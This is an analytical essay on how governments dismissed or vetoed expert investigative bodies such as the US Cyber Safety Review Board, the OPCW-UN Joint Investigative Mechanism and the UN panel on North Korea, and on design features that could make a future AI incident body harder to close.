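The US Cyber Safety Review Board lost all its members in one day. President Biden had ordered its creation in 2021 to study major cyber incidents, and The Record describes it as loosely modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board. Its 20 members, from government and industry, completed three reviews, including one on a 2023 attack in which Chinese hackers got into US government email through Microsoft's systems. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. In December 2024 it announced that its next review would cover Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign inside American telephone networks.

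On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump took office, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security issued a memo ending all memberships of the department's advisory committees. The memo did not name the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*. Its stated aim was to eliminate "the misuse of resources" and put national security first in the department's work (The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*). The dismissals left the board's inquiry into Chinese hacking of telephone companies without investigators, although nothing in the stated aim suggests an intent to protect the hackers or the companies.

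Critics fairly objected that some board members worked for technology companies that competed with, or sold to, the companies under review. They also noted that members served part-time and could not compel anyone to give them evidence. Defenders usually replied that members could step aside when they had a conflict, and that only people from industry had the necessary skills. In 2023, the Homeland Security Department had asked Congress to give the board a permanent legal basis and the power to demand evidence. The criticisms justified reforming the board but did not justify leaving it empty during an inquiry.

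CISA, the government's cyber security agency, had advertised the board's direct path to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the President as a strength, but that closeness also allowed one official to dismiss every member. In a letter of 30 May 2025, published by the Office of Senator Mark Warner, senators complained that the department had still not re-established the board after more than four months. It is unclear whether the board had any members again in 2026.

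### Refusing to renew: chemical attacks in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, had a mission in Syria that could determine whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them. In August 2015, with Russia's support, the UN Security Council created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible.

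According to OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the Mechanism found Syrian government forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It found Islamic State responsible for attacks at Marea and Um-Housh.

The Security Council had to renew the Mechanism's mandate every year. The 2016 renewal came late, and Uruguay's representative said that six months passed before the Mechanism was working again. Many experienced staff had left by then.

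The Mechanism's report on Khan Shaykhun was due on 26 October 2017, three weeks before its mandate expired. The United States called a vote on renewal for 24 October, but Russia's representative, Vassily Nebenzia, wanted to wait until 7 November so that members could discuss the report first. His British colleague, Matthew Rycroft, replied that linking the mandate to the report was itself political. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism* records both arguments.

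Both men had a point. A council should be able to check an investigator's work before extending the mandate, but investigators who know that their jobs depend on the next report have a reason to soften it. The Security Council could have avoided the dispute by setting the renewal date well away from any major finding. It voted four times in less than four weeks:

| Date in 2017 | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Why it failed |
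|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | One-year extension, drafted by the United States | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November | One-year extension with new language on methods, drafted by the United States | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November | Extension with changes to the investigation, drafted by Russia | 4 | 7 | 4 | Too few votes |
| 17 November | 30-day extension, drafted by Japan | 12 | 2 | 1 | Russian veto |

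Russia's three main objections were that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun, lacked a full chain of custody for their evidence, and had paid too little attention to armed groups. Its draft would have sent teams to the town and to Shayrat, the Syrian airbase at the centre of the case. Support for site visits extended beyond Syria's allies. China and Bolivia agreed with Russia, and Egypt, which had voted for the October text, also wanted investigators to go to the sites and collect samples.

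The Mechanism had explained, as China's representative acknowledged, that its staff did not visit the site because of the danger and the time that had passed. The gap in the chain of custody mattered less because samples from the Syrian government also contained sarin. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate*, the second American draft stressed high standards of method and encouraged the Mechanism to tell the Council when it could not reach a site. But the draft did not order a visit or reopen earlier findings. Italy's representative said that any new text had to uphold the credibility of past investigations.

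Japan's proposal is the best test of Russia's reasons. It would have extended the Mechanism for 30 days and given the UN Secretary-General 20 days to prepare proposals on its structure and methods. The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, said that some of its language was virtually the same as Russia's own. Nebenzia answered for Russia that he had already ruled out a short technical extension and that the Council should not endorse baseless accusations against Syria, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017). If Russia had mainly wanted better methods, it would have lost little by waiting a month, so its main objection was probably to the accusation against its ally.

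### Moving the work to a body without a veto

The Mechanism's supporters then took the issue to the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, none of whom has a veto. Eleven governments called a special meeting for June 2018, and Britain proposed giving the OPCW the job of identifying attackers. Under the Convention, members first seek consensus on matters of substance. If they cannot reach it, they wait 24 hours, after which two-thirds of those present and voting can decide.

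OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records 82 votes in favour of the proposal and 24 against. McLeish's *Chemical weapons* reports that another 26 members abstained, but abstentions do not count towards the total. The proposal therefore won 77% of the votes cast, although only 42% of the convention's 193 members supported it. China, India, Iran, Russia and South Africa all voted against it.

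Russia argued that only the Security Council could take coercive measures against a state, and that attribution was part of that power. Iran argued more narrowly that the convention gave the OPCW's staff no right to assign responsibility. Supporters of the decision replied that identifying attackers fell within the convention's purpose. They had the better case against Russia, because a finding about who dropped a gas cylinder does not force anyone to act. Russia's rule would also let a permanent member use its veto to decide whom investigators could blame. Iran's objection was more serious, since the members were giving the staff a new job by majority vote without amending the treaty.

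After the vote, Russia's envoy cast doubt on the OPCW's future, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Envoy* (2018). Opponents then tried to block funding for the new work. In October 2018 the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller group of members, voted 27 to 5, with eight abstentions, for a budget that included it. The budget failed because approval required two-thirds of all 41 council members, or 28 votes. In November the full membership passed the budget by 99 votes to 27, with 18 abstentions. Supporters had won a larger share of the votes in October, but under the Executive Council's rule an abstention or absence had the same effect as a vote against.

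The new group, the Investigation and Identification Team, began work in June 2019, 19 months after the Mechanism closed. In April 2018, during this gap, a chlorine attack hit the Syrian town of Douma. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets a week later, without waiting for an international finding on who was responsible. With the Mechanism closed, they relied on their own assessments. The team attributed the attack to the Syrian air force in January 2023.

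The team's first report, in 2020, held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks in 2017, and a year later the convention's members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights in response. But the team could not force anyone to cooperate, and Syria refused until Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. OPCW (2026), the team's fifth report, came out more than nine years after the chlorine attack it covers, at Kafr Zeita in October 2016. The investigators had full access to Syria for the first time and reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. They found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the chlorine cylinder.

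The European Union said in January 2026 that it had "full confidence" in the team's impartiality, according to The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks*. Russia had continued to call the team illegitimate. So although the evidence has changed since 2018, each side's view of the experts has changed little.

In 2026 inspectors working with Syria's new government found undeclared chemical weapons. Flatoff (2026) reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that the government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt* (cash.ch) reports that some of the munitions resembled those used at Khan Shaykhun, the attack that led to the Mechanism's end. The resemblance makes the Mechanism's finding more credible, though it does not prove who used the munitions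 in that attack, and the new government has good reason to expose its predecessor.

### Closing the panel but keeping the sanctions

The Security Council's panel on North Korea lasted much longer. From 2009 its eight members, appointed by the UN Secretary-General, helped a Council committee monitor sanctions. They normally included a national of each permanent member. The Russian and Chinese governments found it hard to dismiss a finding that experts from their own countries had accepted.

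Governments had been interfering with the panel's reports for years. China blocked publication of one in 2011. In 2018 Haley accused Russia of pressing the experts to remove evidence of Russian violations, and the United States held up the altered report. The Council still kept renewing the panel's mandate unanimously for 14 years.

In March 2024 the Council postponed the next renewal vote from 22 to 28 March to allow more negotiation. The extra time did not seem to produce a new text, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it, and the panel's mandate ended on 30 April.

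Russia complained that the experts published biased information, relied on newspaper headlines and poor photographs, and took up trivial matters. It also objected that the sanctions on North Korea had no end date, and wanted to add a clause that would end them after a year unless the Council renewed them. China also thought that sanctions should not be indefinite. How long sanctions should last was a reasonable thing to debate, but it was a question about the Council's policy, not the experts' work.

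The American representative said Russia vetoed the panel's renewal because the panel had begun in the previous year to report Russia's own violations. South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* records both statements. The timing supports the American explanation, since Russia had accepted annual renewals for 14 years and withdrew its support while North Korea was supplying weapons for Russia's war in Ukraine.

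The draft resolution to renew the panel's mandate had already made concessions to Russia. Malta's representative pointed out that it linked renewal to wider discussions about the sanctions and made the panel's midterm report confidential. Russia vetoed it anyway, and the panel lost its mandate.

Russia could close the panel alone because the panel needed a Council vote to continue. It could not lift the sanctions, because they remain in force until the Council votes to end them, and the United States can veto that. The disputed texts on troop withdrawals in 1947 had worked the same way.

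### The eleven-state substitute

In October 2024, eleven countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team: South Korea, Japan, the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The team's first report, in May 2025, described military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, including shipments of artillery shells and ballistic missiles.

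The team can publish evidence that Russia would have tried to remove from a UN report, and it doesn't need anyone's vote to continue. But all 11 members are American allies or close partners. Russia and China have no experts on the team, and North Korea has called it unlawful. The Security Council had urged every UN member to cooperate with the old panel, but the UN has given no similar instruction for the new team. An African port official who receives a question from the team may work for a government that doesn't want to take sides.

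The substitute team had probably lost some acceptance before it existed. Russia had stopped accepting the old panel's findings once they concerned Russia, so a better-designed substitute could not have regained Russia's acceptance. Governments outside both camps may be the more important audience. For them, the OPCW's team has a stronger claim to be impartial, because the OPCW has 193 members and the team's staff come from all five of its regional groups. An American ally may find both teams equally convincing, but a government such as India's, which opposed the 2018 decision and still belongs to the OPCW, at least has a say in supervising the OPCW's team.

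### Making a body harder to close

Fixed terms protect members from dismissal for an unwelcome finding only if officials obey the rules. US law allows a president to remove a member of the National Transportation Safety Board only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 President Trump removed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. International officials are not much safer. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, accusing him of mismanagement. Bustani thought the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which could have complicated the case for war. The convention's members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation,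 but did not reinstate him.

Bustani's case also shows that majority voting, which can protect experts from one powerful government, can help that government remove them. In 2002, when the United States was paying more than a fifth of the organisation's budget, member states removed an independent director under the same two-thirds rule that rescued attribution in 2018. Fixed terms have a drawback too, because a council may be stuck for years with someone who is incompetent or whose knowledge is out of date. In a field that changes as quickly as AI, a single term of about five years would be a reasonable compromise.

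An expert body is also more likely to survive if its mandate comes up for renewal less often. Suppose each of the five permanent members independently has a 2% chance of vetoing a renewal. The body then has a 0.98⁵, or about 90%, chance of surviving any one vote. It has a 36% chance of surviving ten annual votes, but an 82% chance of surviving two votes held five years apart. The real advantage is probably smaller, because a government with five years of complaints could be more likely to veto at each vote.

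Renewal by default would go further. The body would continue until the Council voted to close it, and a permanent member that valued it could veto its closure. The disadvantage is that a useless body would be just as hard to close and could persist, as the Military Staff Committee has. A review every few years could limit this problem if the reviewers could recommend changes and the body did not expire when members disagreed about them.

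A default rule can decide a legal question while states continue to dispute the result. In 2015 the Security Council lifted sanctions on Iran under a nuclear agreement, but arranged for them to return automatically after a complaint unless it voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025. A resolution to continue the relief won only four votes, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China declared the process invalid and refused to recognise the result. If an AI expert body survived only because of a default rule, a state could likewise deny that the body still existed and refuse to hand over logs.

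### Publication and money

If experts have the right to publish, a government cannot suppress a finding by closing the body that made it. The Joint Investigative Mechanism ended, but its reports remained public, and the OPCW's members quoted them when they created the new team. An AI incident body's rules could, for example, require it to publish each finding 30 days after sending it to the Council, with secret details in a separate annex. Governments could attach objections but could not delay publication.

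Some governments would share less if they could not control what the experts published. State B's army, for example, might let experts examine its network records if nothing could be published without its consent, but otherwise might supply a summary or nothing at all. The experts could reduce this problem by agreeing with each supplier in advance which technical details would stay secret, but they should not let a supplier withhold the conclusion.

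In 1999 the UN Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the inspection commission that Blix led. It funded the commission with 0.8% of Iraq's supervised oil sales, so no government could threaten to withhold its annual contribution. The commission's inspectors were UN employees, whereas UNSCOM had depended heavily on staff lent by governments. American newspapers reported that year that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to spy on Iraq. The new arrangement made the inspectors more independent of Washington but gave them no power over what Washington did with their advice.

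Voluntary donations are quicker to arrange, but they let critics say the body works for its donors. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to create a separate office to preserve evidence of crimes in Syria for future trials. The office relied at first on voluntary contributions, many from Western governments. Russia argued that the Assembly had no right to set it up. In 2020 the office moved onto the regular UN budget, which gave it steadier funding and a better claim to represent all member states, although Russia continued to oppose it.

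A levy on AI developers would make the body depend on the companies it investigates. Governments could instead pay several years of its costs in advance, into a fund they could not withdraw from. This would be expensive upfront, and the richest countries would pay most of it, but a donor that disliked one finding could not cut off funding for the next one. The UN's AI panel already has some protection because it answers to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. But its budget depends on the UN's members, and the largest contributor, the United States, opposed the panel's membership.

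### Preparing a successor in advance

None of these protections would make State A cooperate. If a majority of governments keeps the body open after State A tries to close it, the experts may still lose access to the company's logs. In a dispute between the United States and China, a substitute body led by each country would probably convince that country's allies or partners, but the generals on both sides would have two expert reports and no shared account of the facts.

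Governments could still prepare for a closure better than they did in 2017. On the Mechanism's last day, Ukraine's representative complained that further efforts would have to start from scratch. An AI body's founding text could name a successor, for example a team answerable to a conference of all member states. If the Council failed to renew the mandate, that team would automatically receive the records, the staff contracts and the money already paid. State A might still reject the successor, despite having agreed to the procedure, but the experts could keep working on the evidence they already had.
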